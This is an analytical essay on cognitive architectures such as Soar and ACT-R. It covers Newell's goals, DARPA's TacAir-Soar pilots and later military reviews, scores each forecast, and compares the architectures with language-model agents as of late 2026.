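Langley's 2017 review provides a better measure, because it lists aspects of human intelligence that architecture researchers had largely neglected. Besides understanding stories, he names creativity, emotion, personality, thinking about one's own thinking, and forming new concepts. One of his examples is a puzzle about a chessboard with two opposite corner squares cut off. The task is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the 62 that remain. People don't solve it by trying out arrangements. They solve it by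 noticing that a domino always covers one black and one white square, while the missing corners are the same colour, so the dominoes can't fit. Architectures are good at searching through arrangements, but Langley thought that reformulating a problem to make the search unnecessary was still a challenge for them.

Emotion is an especially old gap. Simon argued in 1967 that emotions help to control what people attend to, a central question in designing an architecture. Fifty years later, Langley found few attempts to build emotions into one, and named Robert Marinier and Laird's project with Soar as a rare exception. He also found few attempts to explain personality, although he thought an architecture might represent it with settings for traits such as persistence in pursuing a goal.

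Langley's list is lenient by Newell's standard. He leaves out the processing of sights, sounds and movements, on the grounds that rats and cockroaches do it well without being intelligent. Newell wanted theories that cover perception and action as well as thought. ACT-R's vision module is mainly a theory of where people direct their attention, not of how they recognise what they see.

The best evidence for Newell's side is that researchers came to agree on the outline of a mind. In 2017 Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom proposed a "standard model of the mind", drawing on Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, Rosenbloom's later architecture. The model has a working memory, separate long-term memories for facts and for skills, and modules for perception and movement, and its thinking proceeds in a sequence of short cycles. In 1987 the builders of Soar and ACT-R had disagreed about whether a mind needs a separate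 memory for facts, but the 2017 model included one.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups had reached it independently, because they had been borrowing from each other for years. The proposal is also only an outline. Its authors distinguished it from an architecture and pointed out where it was still incomplete. It records which parts the builders agree on, but it cannot perform a task or predict how long a person will take to do one.

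Newell's expectation is "partly met" rather than "not met", because he expected a theory to grow by accumulation and ACT-R did grow that way. The same mechanisms in ACT-R explain a good deal about memory, skill, timing and simple learning, and researchers have applied them to tasks as different as driving and learning verbs. But large parts of the range Newell had in mind remained uncovered more than 25 years after his book. Cooper and Shallice also argue that a model's fit may owe more to programming details than to the theory. If they are right, ACT-R explains less than the list of models suggests.

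Anderson and Lebiere added two expectations in 2003. They thought ACT-R's treatment of language and development would improve if researchers applied it in depth to more examples without changing its design, though they said "we could be surprised". For language, researchers still gave little attention to the understanding of connected events, so this condition was not met. Anderson and Lebiere also believed that if researchers of every school pursued a broad range of criteria, the distinctions between their theories would dissolve. The standard model shows some of this among architectures that were already closely related, but connectionists did not adopt Newell's list as a common goal. Both expectations are "qualified" in firmness, and the verdict on both is "cannot be scored".

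## Targets with deadlines in military and DARPA programs

In the 1990s DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for advanced research, sponsored the Soar researchers, who built simulated pilots that flew in a large military exercise in 1997. A research sponsor like DARPA budgets by the year, has to decide whether to renew each project, and may need results for an event with a fixed date. Nobody had set a deadline for a theory of the whole mind, so Newell, Anderson and their colleagues could discuss one for decades without a timetable.

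A deadline like this shows what the sponsor and the researchers agreed to attempt, but not what they expected to achieve. A group that thinks it has a one-in-five chance of success may take the contract anyway, and another may promise less than it expects to deliver because it could lose its next grant if it misses a target.

### Simulated pilots for the 1997 exercise

In 1992, Soar researchers began the project that became TacAir-Soar. When pilots train in simulators against aircraft flown by a program, they can learn to recognise the program and exploit its weaknesses. The researchers therefore wanted automated pilots that trainees could not tell apart from human ones. These agents had to combine planning with fast reactions, adapt to unexpected situations, learn from experience, and have people's cognitive limits as well as their strengths. The researchers started with two simple tactical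 flight scenarios.

Three institutions shared the work. *Intelligent Agents for the Synthetic Battlefield* (1997) describes a first phase in which they built individual agents for fixed-wing aircraft, such as fighters. In the second phase, the University of Michigan gave these simulated pilots more missions and abilities, Carnegie Mellon continued to work on natural language, and the Information Sciences Institute of the University of Southern California turned to helicopters. DARPA aimed for several thousand simulated entities in a single exercise. The helicopter group later built simulated commanders as well as pilots. Soar had appealed to this group because it was designed to combine many abilities in one agent and was both a tool for building AI systems and a theory of human cognition.

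TacAir-Soar's automated pilots first flew against expert human pilots in constrained air-combat simulations. Their largest test was Synthetic Theater of War 1997, an operational training exercise that ran for 48 continuous hours. Jones, Laird and colleagues (1999) report in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* that TacAir-Soar flew every US fixed-wing aircraft in the exercise. The pilots carried out complex plans in real time, tracked the situation around them, coordinated with people and other simulated forces, and accepted new orders in flight. They could fly most of the US military's fixed-wing missions. By 1999 the system was in place at a naval air station in Oceana and an Air Force laboratory in Mesa, Arizona, and the company Soar Technology had taken on the job of transferring it to the armed forces.

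The target of supplying automated pilots for the 1997 exercise counts as "met", and the evidence is good. The system had to work for two days and nights in a training exercise, which is harder than a short demonstration of a research program.

The target of humanlike pilots is "partly met". Jones and colleagues do not list learning from experience among the pilots' abilities, although it was one of the project's first requirements and the ability for which Soar was best known. They call the pilots' behaviour "believable" and humanlike, but this is the builders' own judgment, and 48 hours of flying is better evidence that the pilots were reliable than that they resembled people.

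The pilots handled a good deal of variety within one job, but that job was far from the full range of tasks in the three-part goal of 1987. Jones and colleagues describe their innovation as "primarily a matter of scale and integration", and getting many abilities to work together in real time is a large part of what a general system needs. But programmers had decided which abilities a pilot needed and supplied the knowledge for them. The researchers could keep Soar and build on their earlier agents when they moved to helicopters, but they still needed a second phase of the project and a separate team to produce the new pilots. A general agent would have done more of that work by learning.

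### Rosenbloom's view of the military work

In the podcast interview *BI 158 Paul Rosenbloom* (Brain Inspired, 2023), Rosenbloom called the simulation of pilots and commanders "highly successful" but said it took him away from the kind of research he liked. He had discovered that applications didn't interest him, even though their benefits were high, and apart from this work he had avoided building anything beyond a toy. He said the group had decided together that the military work was the right thing to do with Soar, and he still thought so.

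Rosenbloom was burned out by the end of it and could not see how to make further progress on Soar in the way he wanted. The institute's director then invited him to look for new research directions across computer science. He worked on subjects as different as sensor networks and automated building construction, and returned to cognitive architectures about ten years later with Sigma.

Rosenbloom's account only partly supports the conclusion that DARPA's deadline delayed the search for general intelligence. He gives two reasons for leaving, and one of them, being stuck on Soar, might have driven him away even without the simulated pilots. Laird stayed with the project, and his group later added the memories and the new learning mechanism that Soar had lacked. But Rosenbloom was one of the three people who had bet on Soar in 1983, and he was the one most drawn to basic questions about its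 design. The project met its target, but a verdict of "met" leaves out that it also lost him for a decade.

### The National Research Council's goals of 1998

The year after the exercise, a National Research Council panel gave the US military its report, *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (Pew and Mavor, 1998). The panel had spent 18 months independently reviewing how military simulations represented people, from single soldiers to whole command structures. It wanted simulated soldiers and units whose visible actions followed from realistic decisions. This meant modelling attention, memory, learning and planning, as well as the effects of workload, stress and training.

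The panel divided its advice to the Defense Modeling and Simulation Office into three periods, as its executive summary, published by the National Academies, explains:

- **Short term:** collect data on human performance from real operations, war games and laboratories, and develop procedures for accrediting models.
- **Intermediate term:** extend the analysis of military tasks and support sustained work on models in selected areas.
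- **Long term:** support the theory and behavioural research that could lead to later generations of models.

Work on all three was to begin at once. The panel ranked its recommendations by priority, with data first and basic research last.

Accreditation was the most concrete of these goals. Developers would have to prove that a model ran and did what its design required, and compare its behaviour with people's under at least some conditions. They would also have to describe the range of predictions it could make and document it well enough for others to change it. The panel wanted the team comparing the model with people to include specialists who had not helped build it. The panel considered complete validation impossible for models this complex, so each one needed testing only for its intended use.

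The panel asked for this because it had seen "very little quality control" in the models then in use. Most had never undergone rigorous quantitative validation, and measures of performance on military tasks were poor or did not exist. These remarks were about military models in general, but they are a reason for caution about TacAir-Soar's reputation for realism, since in 1998 there was no accepted measure of how closely a simulated pilot resembled a real one.

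Twenty-eight years later, the short and intermediate terms are over by any reasonable reading, but their goals still "cannot be scored". The panel gave no years and did not specify how much data or how good a model would be enough. It was also advising an office on what to support, and the office had not promised to follow the advice. The long-term goal cannot be scored either, because research that "could lead" to better models may do so at any time.

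Some evidence suggests that the work remained unfinished. Ten years after the panel reported, the Defense Department was still looking for ways to fill the gaps. Slides for the National Academies' *Behavioral Modeling and Simulation* (2008) describe a new committee that was to find out how research outside the department might help and draw up a plan for the near, middle and far term. The new study also covered organisations and whole societies, so some of the gaps may have been new.

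The 1998 panel's one prediction about architectures was that any single one was unlikely, "even in the future", to meet all the military's modelling needs. The panel saw advantages in having only one, since every new architecture needs its own tools and support, and developers who share an architecture can reuse each other's work. But it thought choosing one would be a mistake because people behave so differently from one task and setting to another. It recommended continuing with several promising architectures and putting some money into alternatives.

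This was much more cautious than Newell's hope for one set of mechanisms. The two positions do not quite contradict each other, because Newell wanted a theory of one mind while the military also needed models of units and command structures. No later version of Soar or ACT-R has proved the panel wrong, but a prediction that something will never happen cannot be finally confirmed, so the verdict is "cannot be scored". The firmness is "qualified". The panel called the modelling of individuals and groups "quite possibly the most difficult task humans have yet undertaken", which was an unusual thing to tell a sponsor and helps explain the missing dates.

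### The ingredients of integrated cognition

In the early 2000s DARPA conceived a more ambitious research program on "integrated cognition", meaning a single system that could choose among many ways of learning and reasoning as the situation required. The agency asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Defense Department, to list what such a system would need and assess how much existing architectures could supply. The result was *Integrated Cognition* (Rolfe and Haugh, 2004), which also has a 2006 copyright date.

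Rolfe and Haugh arranged 38 ingredients along six axes, trying to put the easier ones near the centre of the diagram and the harder ones near the edge. They admitted that some of the ordering was debatable.

| Axis | Ingredients, roughly from easier to harder |
|---|---|
| Levels of mind | Instinct, learned reactions, deliberation, reflection, self-reflection, self-consciousness |
| Unification of behaviour | Reactive, planning, goal-driven, understanding, creativity, consciousness |
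| Learning strategies | Rote, stimulus and response, learning from mistakes, instruction, discourse, exploration and discovery |
| Reasoning domains | Time, space, causality, resources, common sense, preferences, purposes and taboos |
| Reasoning mechanisms | Deductive, nonmonotonic, probabilistic, inductive, abductive, analogical |
| Knowledge | Facts about meaning, facts about events, concepts, components, relations, stories, lessons |

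Nonmonotonic reasoning lets a system withdraw a conclusion when it learns of an exception, and abductive reasoning is the search for the best explanation of something, as in a medical diagnosis.

The levels of mind come from Minsky, who explained them with a story about Joan, a woman crossing a street on her way to present a report. She hears a sound and turns her head, which is instinct. She has learned that an oncoming car requires a further reaction. She imagines alternative futures as she thinks about what to say at the meeting, which is deliberation. After sprinting across the road, she thinks back over her decision, which is reflection. When she realises that her injured knee might have given way, she is thinking about herself as well as the decision. Finally, she wonders what her friends would have thought of her, which Minsky classes as self-consciousness.

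Rolfe and Haugh called each axis difficult by itself and progress on several at once "DARPA hard". They assumed that a human-level machine would need many distinct parts, perhaps hundreds, with different structures and ways of reasoning. Their example design has 61 groups of functions, whereas Soar in 1987 had a single long-term memory and a single learning mechanism. They acknowledged that cognitive scientists had placed much hope in a unifying strategy, but reported that numerous researchers were giving it up. They suggested embedding Soar and ACT-R in a larger system, where programs built with them could serve as components.

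Their premise was an opinion many researchers shared, and the study did not test it. Chunking and ACT-R's memory formula had already shown that a long list of abilities does not by itself mean each one needs its own mechanism. The better evidence for the premise is that Soar's builders had to add parts as they tried to extend its range.

### How the builders rated their architectures

The study covered fifteen systems or families of tools, six established and nine new. The researchers who had built each one rated it after a series of discussions. Laird and Robert Wray of Soar Technology assessed Soar, and Anderson and Lebiere assessed ACT-R, a year after grading it on the Newell test.

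The charts in Rolfe and Haugh show that the established architectures covered mainly the ingredients near the centre of the diagram. None of the fifteen had the mechanisms to cover all of it. They were weak at self-reflection and at sharing knowledge with other systems. Their learning mostly refined their existing knowledge, and few were designed to understand anything beyond it. When a project needed an ingredient that Soar or ACT-R lacked, its programmers usually had to do a lot of low-level work to supply it.

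As with the Newell test, the builders were judging their own work, so these negative findings are more believable than the positive ones. Some of the newer systems appeared much closer to the edge of the diagram, but Rolfe and Haugh warned that parts of them might not exist yet. A planned architecture can have every ability its designer intends, while many people had run into the limits of Soar and ACT-R over years of use.

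The ratings also combine modifications of Soar with applications written in it. The charts put both in one category, which covers what an architecture's builders had achieved by means other than its core. Only the modifications could count against the 1987 forecast about missing mechanisms. The distinction did not matter for the study's purpose, because somebody planning a DARPA program just needed to know that an ability was available.

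### A five-year-old's intelligence, on a schedule

The program's plan set the most ambitious target with a timetable in this section. According to Rolfe and Haugh, the system would first demonstrate learning and reasoning "at the level of a 5-year-old child, but lacking in experience". It would then tackle deeper, more complex problems of military interest in the third and fourth years. They wrote that no computer had the intelligence of a five-year-old after decades of research, so DARPA was hoping to close this gap in two or three years.

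The years in the plan count from the start of the program, but Rolfe and Haugh gave no starting date and said only that DARPA had conceived the program. Both targets therefore "cannot be scored", although their wording is plain. If the program had begun in 2005, its fourth year would have ended in 2009. Soar and ACT-R did not have a five-year-old's intelligence by then. Most five-year-olds can follow a story, and in 2017 Langley still listed understanding stories among the problems neglected in their development.

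It is also unclear what would have counted as success. Much of what a five-year-old can do depends on five years of experience. Someone has to decide which abilities remain without it, and the answer could range from a newborn's capacity to learn to everything a child can do except recall facts. Rolfe and Haugh's descriptions of the harder ingredients are no easier to use as tests. They expected a system with the highest kind of unification to be able to pass the Turing test "with many different individuals", but did not say how many or how long the conversations would be.

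In the mid-2000s, DARPA started a related program called Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures. Research teams were to design architectures based on psychology and neuroscience, then build and test them. DARPA ended the program after the design phase, so there is no way to tell whether the architectures would have met their targets.

### Narrow and broad targets

| Target | Deadline | Verdict | Firmness |
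|---|---|---|---|
| Automated pilots for US fixed-wing aircraft in a large exercise | 1997 | Met | Plain |
| Pilots that resemble people and learn from experience | 1997 | Partly met | Plain |
| Performance data and accreditation procedures for military models | "Short term" from 1998 | Cannot be scored | Plain |
| Better task analysis and sustained work on selected models | "Intermediate term" from 1998 | Cannot be scored | Plain |
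| Theory that could lead to later generations of models | "Long term" from 1998 | Cannot be scored | Qualified |
| A five-year-old's learning and reasoning | Before the program's third year | Cannot be scored | Plain |
| Complex military problems | The program's third and fourth years | Cannot be scored | Plain |

The only target that the researchers clearly met was also the narrowest. Most of the broad targets can't be scored as failures, because they lacked a calendar date, an agreed test or a program to carry them out. The record therefore doesn't show that narrow targets succeed and broad ones fail. The broad targets probably lacked these things because their steps were hard to specify. A sponsor can say what a simulated pilot has to do, because real pilots already do it, and can schedule the exercise. Nobody could describe the steps to a five-year-old's intelligence that way, so any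 schedule for them was largely a guess.

Simulated flying also avoided some of the hardest problems. A simulator can give an agent another aircraft's position as data, so the agent doesn't have to recognise the aircraft in an image. Programmers can turn pilots' orders and standard procedures into rules, whereas a child's common sense has never been written down. TacAir-Soar deserves credit for agents that responded in real time and coped with what other participants did, but its programmers knew in advance what sort of world those agents would meet.

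This affects how far the 1997 success supports the larger expectation. Each new job required people to supply more knowledge. If Soar's pilots had learned to fly helicopters, or to do some unrelated job, mainly from instruction and practice, the exercise would have been a step towards the 1987 goal. Engineers who build such agents call the result brittleness, meaning that a system can do well within its area of expertise and then behave unreasonably in conditions nobody anticipated. A sponsor can manage this by using the agent only for the missions it was built for, but someone who wants an agent for the full range of tasks cannot.

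## How broadly capable systems arrived, and what the architects said

Some systems can now move from one task to another without programmers writing new rules for each, but they did not come from Soar or ACT-R. They are built around large language models, neural networks that learn mainly by predicting text.

### Training instead of hand-written knowledge

A language model takes a passage and gives a probability to every word or fragment of a word that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to make the word that actually followed more probable. The usual measure of error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct word. If training raises p from 0.25 to 0.5, the error falls from 1.39 to 0.69. Grammar, facts and patterns of argument all help to predict text, so a large model learns a good deal of each.

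Developers then add reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. Soar's reinforcement learning follows the same principle, but it adjusts numbers in rules that identify the operator they apply to, whereas training a language model adjusts billions of weights that nobody has assigned a meaning.

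Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, sums up this history in *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, an episode of the podcast *Machine Learning: How Did We Get Here?* He says researchers tried for fifty years to write intelligent programs by hand, then discovered about a decade ago that training them was "much easier and much more successful". His summary is a little unfair to Soar, since its largest programs learned most of their rules. But what Soar learned by chunking depended on knowledge that people had put in. A language model learns from text that people wrote for other purposes, and there is vastly more of that text than of knowledge written for Soar.

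People still design part of a language model. Nearly all current models use the transformer, an arrangement of layers that Google researchers published in 2017. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes how deep-learning researchers gradually converged on a few such building blocks. A transformer even fits the definition of an architecture, because its layout stays fixed while the weights change. But its designers decided less than Soar's builders, who chose what kinds of memory a mind has, where its goals come from and how it selects its next step. The transformer's designers decided how numbers pass from layer to layer and left nearly everything else to training.

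### The range of tasks

The first part of the 1987 goal was to work on the full range of tasks, from routine jobs to extremely difficult open-ended problems. A single language model can summarise a contract, correct a program, explain a proof and translate a poem. By contrast, Soar's builders had to reconstruct part of an expert system by hand before Soar could do part of one job. Developers also turn language models into agents by connecting them to tools, such as a web browser, and running them in a loop, so that the model receives the result of each action before choosing the next. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom did not specify how well a system had to perform, so the strongest systems of late 2026 come close to meeting this part of the goal for cognitive tasks.

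The doubts are about long, open-ended work. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an August survey by computer scientists at the University of Alabama, concludes that many cognitive functions "remain fragmented or weakly developed" and that this limits how reliably systems operate over long periods. The survey may understate what the newest models can do, because it relies on earlier papers and models improve within months.

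There is a similar gap in business. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2 December 2026) cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 executives. Four in five said AI helped them get more done, but just 37 per cent had seen any benefit to their organisation's earnings. This fits the idea that models do pieces of work better than whole jobs, but it is weak evidence, because a company can use a capable system badly and higher productivity does not always raise profits.

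### Methods and representations

The second part of the goal was to use all the problem-solving methods and representations that tasks require. Given the eight puzzle, a language model can reason about moves in words, or write and run a search program. It can also show mathematically that some versions of the puzzle have no solution, because sliding tiles reaches only half of the possible arrangements. Each method uses a different representation of the puzzle, and nobody has to prepare these representations for the model.

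It is harder to tell whether a model can invent a representation. Most models can explain why dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corners missing, but they may be remembering the argument about black and white squares, which is in many books. Original research is a better test, and models have now contributed to new mathematics, so recall cannot be the whole explanation. But people often choose the problem, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which ideas were in the training text.

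Soar's own researchers now use language models for work that Soar could not do. The Soar group's publications list includes *NL2GenSym* (2025), which describes a system that uses a language model to turn ordinary language into Soar rules. In 1987 Soar had no means of producing a formal description of a problem. Robert Wray, James Kirk and Laird have since written about getting one from a language model for use in what they call an "LLM-Modulo" system, in which a separate program checks the model's proposals. The check is needed because the model may produce a plausible description that is wrong.

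On present evidence, language models largely satisfy the second part when people have already written about the methods and representations. People disagree about whether the models can reliably create new ones.

### Learning that lasts

The third part was to learn about every aspect of a task and of the system's own performance on it. Language models fall furthest short here. They learn a great deal during training, and they can learn a new word or game within a conversation. But a model's weights do not ordinarily change as people use it, so it loses what it learned in a conversation when the conversation ends, unless another program saves it. Tech.eu compares such models to new employees who need the same guidance repeatedly.

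Many agents get around this by saving notes and reading them later, but they have to interpret the notes every time. In the 1980s, Soar no longer had to consult its puzzle instructions once chunking had turned them into productions. An agent's notes can also grow too long to read, or the agent can fail to find the right one.

Developers could keep training a model on whatever it encounters, but this risks catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new damages older abilities because both depend on the same weights. Chunking leaves existing production rules unchanged, so it does not have this problem in the same form, although a bad new rule can still interfere with good old ones.

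In November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine colleagues reported an attempt to have a model change its own weights directly. According to the Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the researchers gave the model access to its 27 billion weights, a workspace for writing programs, and marked answers to practice mathematics problems. They had switched off the ordinary training tools. The model could test a change by running itself up to 20 times, and then had to submit the change or withdraw it.

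The model submitted three changes in eight sessions and withdrew five. The best raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent, another added 4 percentage points, and the third made no reliable difference. The withdrawals suggest that it can judge its own performance to some extent. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller models either changed nothing or damaged themselves. Nobody had independently repeated the experiment by 26 November. It shows that a model can improve itself a little on one kind of problem, which is far from learning continuously from whatever it does.

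A related experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the same month, had a larger effect. GPT-6 Astra, a much bigger model, changed 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights, raising the small model's score on a 500-problem mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Because one model improved another, the experiment does not show that either could learn from its own experience.

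Some researchers think the problem is solvable. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* is an interview with two researchers who founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He and Javed argue that the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations always need updating. Mark Girolami, chief scientist of the start-up in the Tech.eu article, thinks systems lack continuous learning mainly because of how people design and deploy them, and not necessarily because of a fundamental limit of the architecture. All three have a commercial interest in a solution. They may well be right, but the third part of the goal was still unmet in late 2026.

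### What Soar and ACT-R can do by comparison

Soar comes out ahead on lasting learning and far behind on the range of tasks.

| | Language-model agents, late 2026 | Soar | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Most cognitive tasks, less reliably when the work is long | Tasks for which someone has supplied rules or instruction | Tasks that a researcher has modelled |
| Methods and representations | Words, programs, mathematics and images, with new representations in dispute | Search, recall and imagery, mostly within descriptions that people supply | Recall and productions, within descriptions that people supply |
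| Learning that lasts after release | Saved notes, but usually no change to the weights | New rules, facts, episodes and estimates of reward | New facts and rules, and changes in how easily it recalls old ones |

The Soar group's list gives a good idea of what researchers use the architecture for, with papers from 2025 and 2026 on groups of drones, underwater navigation, assistance for factory workers, and lane changes by self-driving cars. The lane-changing system combines Soar with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Different teams built these applications separately, so the list does not show one Soar agent moving freely among them.

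Other papers cover formal verification, the use of mathematics to prove what a program can and cannot do. One from 2026 translates Soar models into the language of PRISM, a program that calculates how likely a system is to reach a given state. Soar's explicit rules are easier to verify than a neural network's billions of weights, which gives engineers a reason to use Soar where a mistake would be dangerous.

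ACT-R was a theory of human behaviour more than a route to general AI, so a language model does not replace it by having wider abilities. A model that answers faster and more accurately than people is no use for predicting where a tired driver will make mistakes. Several papers on the list test how well language models can help researchers write ACT-R and Soar models. Such help might reduce the hand programming that has always slowed these projects.

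### Rosenbloom's surprise

Paul Rosenbloom discussed language models on the Brain Inspired podcast in January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He said they had gone "way beyond" what he had thought possible with such simple technology. He understood how they worked, but could not see how prediction from large amounts of data produced such coherent answers, and called the result "like magic". His remarks cannot be scored as a forecast because he was describing an old expectation in hindsight.

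He explained that a model trained on descriptions of nearly everything people know must implicitly contain parts of that knowledge. He called it the best approximation yet to the subconscious, but thought it lacked much of what full intelligence requires, particularly the ability to recognize its own errors. Soar's impasses deal with one version of this problem. A language model can always produce another word, even without good grounds for it. Developers have since trained models to work through problems in steps and check their answers, so the criticism is weaker than it was in 2023, though models still make confident mistakes.

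Rosenbloom was also "sure" that the limits of language models would push researchers to add more of the missing capabilities. He stated this prediction plainly but gave no date. The verdict is "met", because agents with added memories, planners and tools are now common. He did not say that these additions would be enough for general intelligence. When discussing the progress of language models themselves, he said that every boom in AI eventually levels off, but that he could never tell when or at what height. His statement about timing is "open" and "cannot be scored".

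Rosenbloom is more restrained in his memoir, *In Search of Insight* (2025). He says in a footnote that language models have "begun to blur the distinction" between machine learning, which he regards as one piece of AI, and the attempt to build a whole mind. He also writes that his ideal is "functional elegance", a wide range of abilities from a small number of mechanisms. Soar moved away from this ideal as Laird added memories and forms of learning. A language model arguably comes closer to it, because two kinds of training produce almost everything it can do. Rosenbloom doesn't draw this conclusion, and he might reply that a trained network is too untidy inside to be elegant.

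### Laird's plans for language models

Laird discussed language models, including how they reason, in a two-part interview with AI and You in October 2024. His aim appears not to have changed. On Mitchell's podcast, Machine Learning: How Did We Get Here?, in May 2026, he was introduced as someone who had spent 40 years trying to build an agent with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

Laird, Wray and colleagues praise language models for retrieving relevant information, but point out that developers train them in advance on an existing body of text. They propose putting a transformer inside Soar as a memory and training it in real time on the agent's own experience. This would give Soar some of a neural network's ability to generalise, and give the network the lasting learning that language models lack. The idea is still a proposal with a list of challenges, and a working system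 would have to deal with catastrophic forgetting. Laird therefore sees a trained network as a possible part of an architecture, and has not treated the success of language models as a reason to abandon Soar.

In *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (2025), Wray, Kirk and Laird describe several cognitive design patterns, which are arrangements of processes and representations that recur in different architectures. They take patterns from before the transformer and look for them in agents that use language models. They also argue that a pattern missing from today's agents points to a likely weakness and to what researchers will work on next. This claim is more useful than saying that agents resemble Soar, because it can be proved wrong. If agents overcome a weakness without adopting the missing pattern, the pattern was not necessary.

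### Whether language-model agents owe anything to Soar

A typical agent in 2026 has a language model, a store of notes, a list of goals and a loop that chooses the next action. An architecture builder can see this as the old design returning, and a software engineer can see it as a database, a task list and a loop, which programmers had used for decades without any theory of the mind.

There is good evidence that cognitive architectures influenced how researchers describe agents. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework with separate memories, a set of actions and a decision process. Some actions affect the outside world, and others read or change the agent's own memory. The paper cites the 1987 Soar paper, the early work on chunking and Laird's later accounts of Soar.

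Sumers and colleagues compare a language model to a set of productions. A production specifies one way to change a string of symbols, while a language model gives probabilities for many possible additions to a text. Neither determines by itself what an agent should do over time. Soar uses a decision procedure for that, and Sumers and colleagues borrow the idea, suggesting that similar methods of control could turn a language model into an agent.

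But they also used their framework to classify agents that other people had already built. If those agents fit it, the categories are useful, but that doesn't show that the agents' designers got their ideas from Soar. Wray, Kirk and Laird, who work in the Soar tradition, raise the same difficulty when they say that different groups arrived at common patterns somewhat independently. A solution that several groups find on their own is probably a good one, but finding it in another system is then poor evidence that anyone copied it.

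*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* argues more strongly for influence. It says that templates from cognitive models and older AI algorithms have "already begun to percolate" into agents. It reasons that agents do jobs that cognitive scientists and AI researchers identified long ago, such as answering questions and solving hard problems, so the old work records which designs suit which problem. This is a sensible reason to read that work, but the paper credits cognitive science and AI in general, and Soar is a small part of both.

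Industry's own guides to agent design look more like software engineering. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) compares several of them. Google's guide describes eight ways to arrange steps in sequence, in parallel or in loops. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, describes four ways for agents to coordinate, such as having one supervise the others. Only the list by Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, names abilities that sound psychological: reflection, using tools, planning and collaboration. The paper points out that agents with the same data flow can serve quite different purposes, so a diagram of that flow does not show what kind of thinking an agent is doing.

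Some companies do use the architects' vocabulary. Sequoia Capital's *“Goldilocks” Agents and the Power of Custom Cognitive Architectures* discusses the views of Harrison Chase, LangChain's founder, and advises developers on building a "custom cognitive architecture". The advice covers tracking and saving an application's state and running jobs in the background. The term has nearly the opposite of its original meaning here, because each application gets its own design, whereas Newell wanted one design for every task.

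Other designs fall in between. *Agentic Design Patterns* (2026) proposes twelve patterns. An architecture researcher would recognise the patterns for selecting the agent's main goal as circumstances change, dividing a goal into steps, and choosing the best action at each step. Any programmer would recognise another, which saves the agent's state so that it can be restored later.

Older work can influence newer work without being cited. Rosenbloom told Brain Inspired that researchers in new fields tend to separate themselves from older ones, as AI researchers once did from cybernetics, and often avoid learning what the older field knew. He thought the neural-network researcher Yann LeCun had recently proposed a cognitive architecture without calling it one. He also pointed to AlphaZero, a game-playing program in which a neural network serves as a kind of memory for a search through possible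 moves. These examples show that trained networks can benefit from a structure that people design around them, but not that the structure came from Soar, since programs were searching through chess moves long before Soar existed.

The more important question for the architectural view is how much such structures add. To answer it, researchers would have to run the same language model on the same tasks with and without each component, and then replace an ordinary loop with something like Soar's decision procedure. The November experiment on self-editing provides a little evidence on the first comparison. Accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points when the model submitted a change without an outside check, and by 6.6 points with the best change under the later procedure, which included a check. But 6.6 was the best of several attempts, and one experiment on mathematics is weak evidence about memories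 or goals. It also provides no evidence on whether a check based on cognitive theory would work better than any other.

A language model with no separate memory or goal system can still attempt a huge variety of tasks, while Soar's decision procedure can do almost nothing until someone supplies knowledge. This counts against the stronger claims for architecture. The architects have a better case when they say that a system needs lasting memory, a way to manage its goals and a way to notice its own failures. Agent builders, including those who haven't read about Soar, keep finding that their systems need these things.

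Even this division of labour may be temporary. Instead of using templates from cognitive science, researchers could let language models design agents. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* warns that this could make agents harder to understand and waste what researchers already know about which designs work. Those concerns are real, but people could have raised them about replacing hand-written rules with training, which still produced more capable systems.
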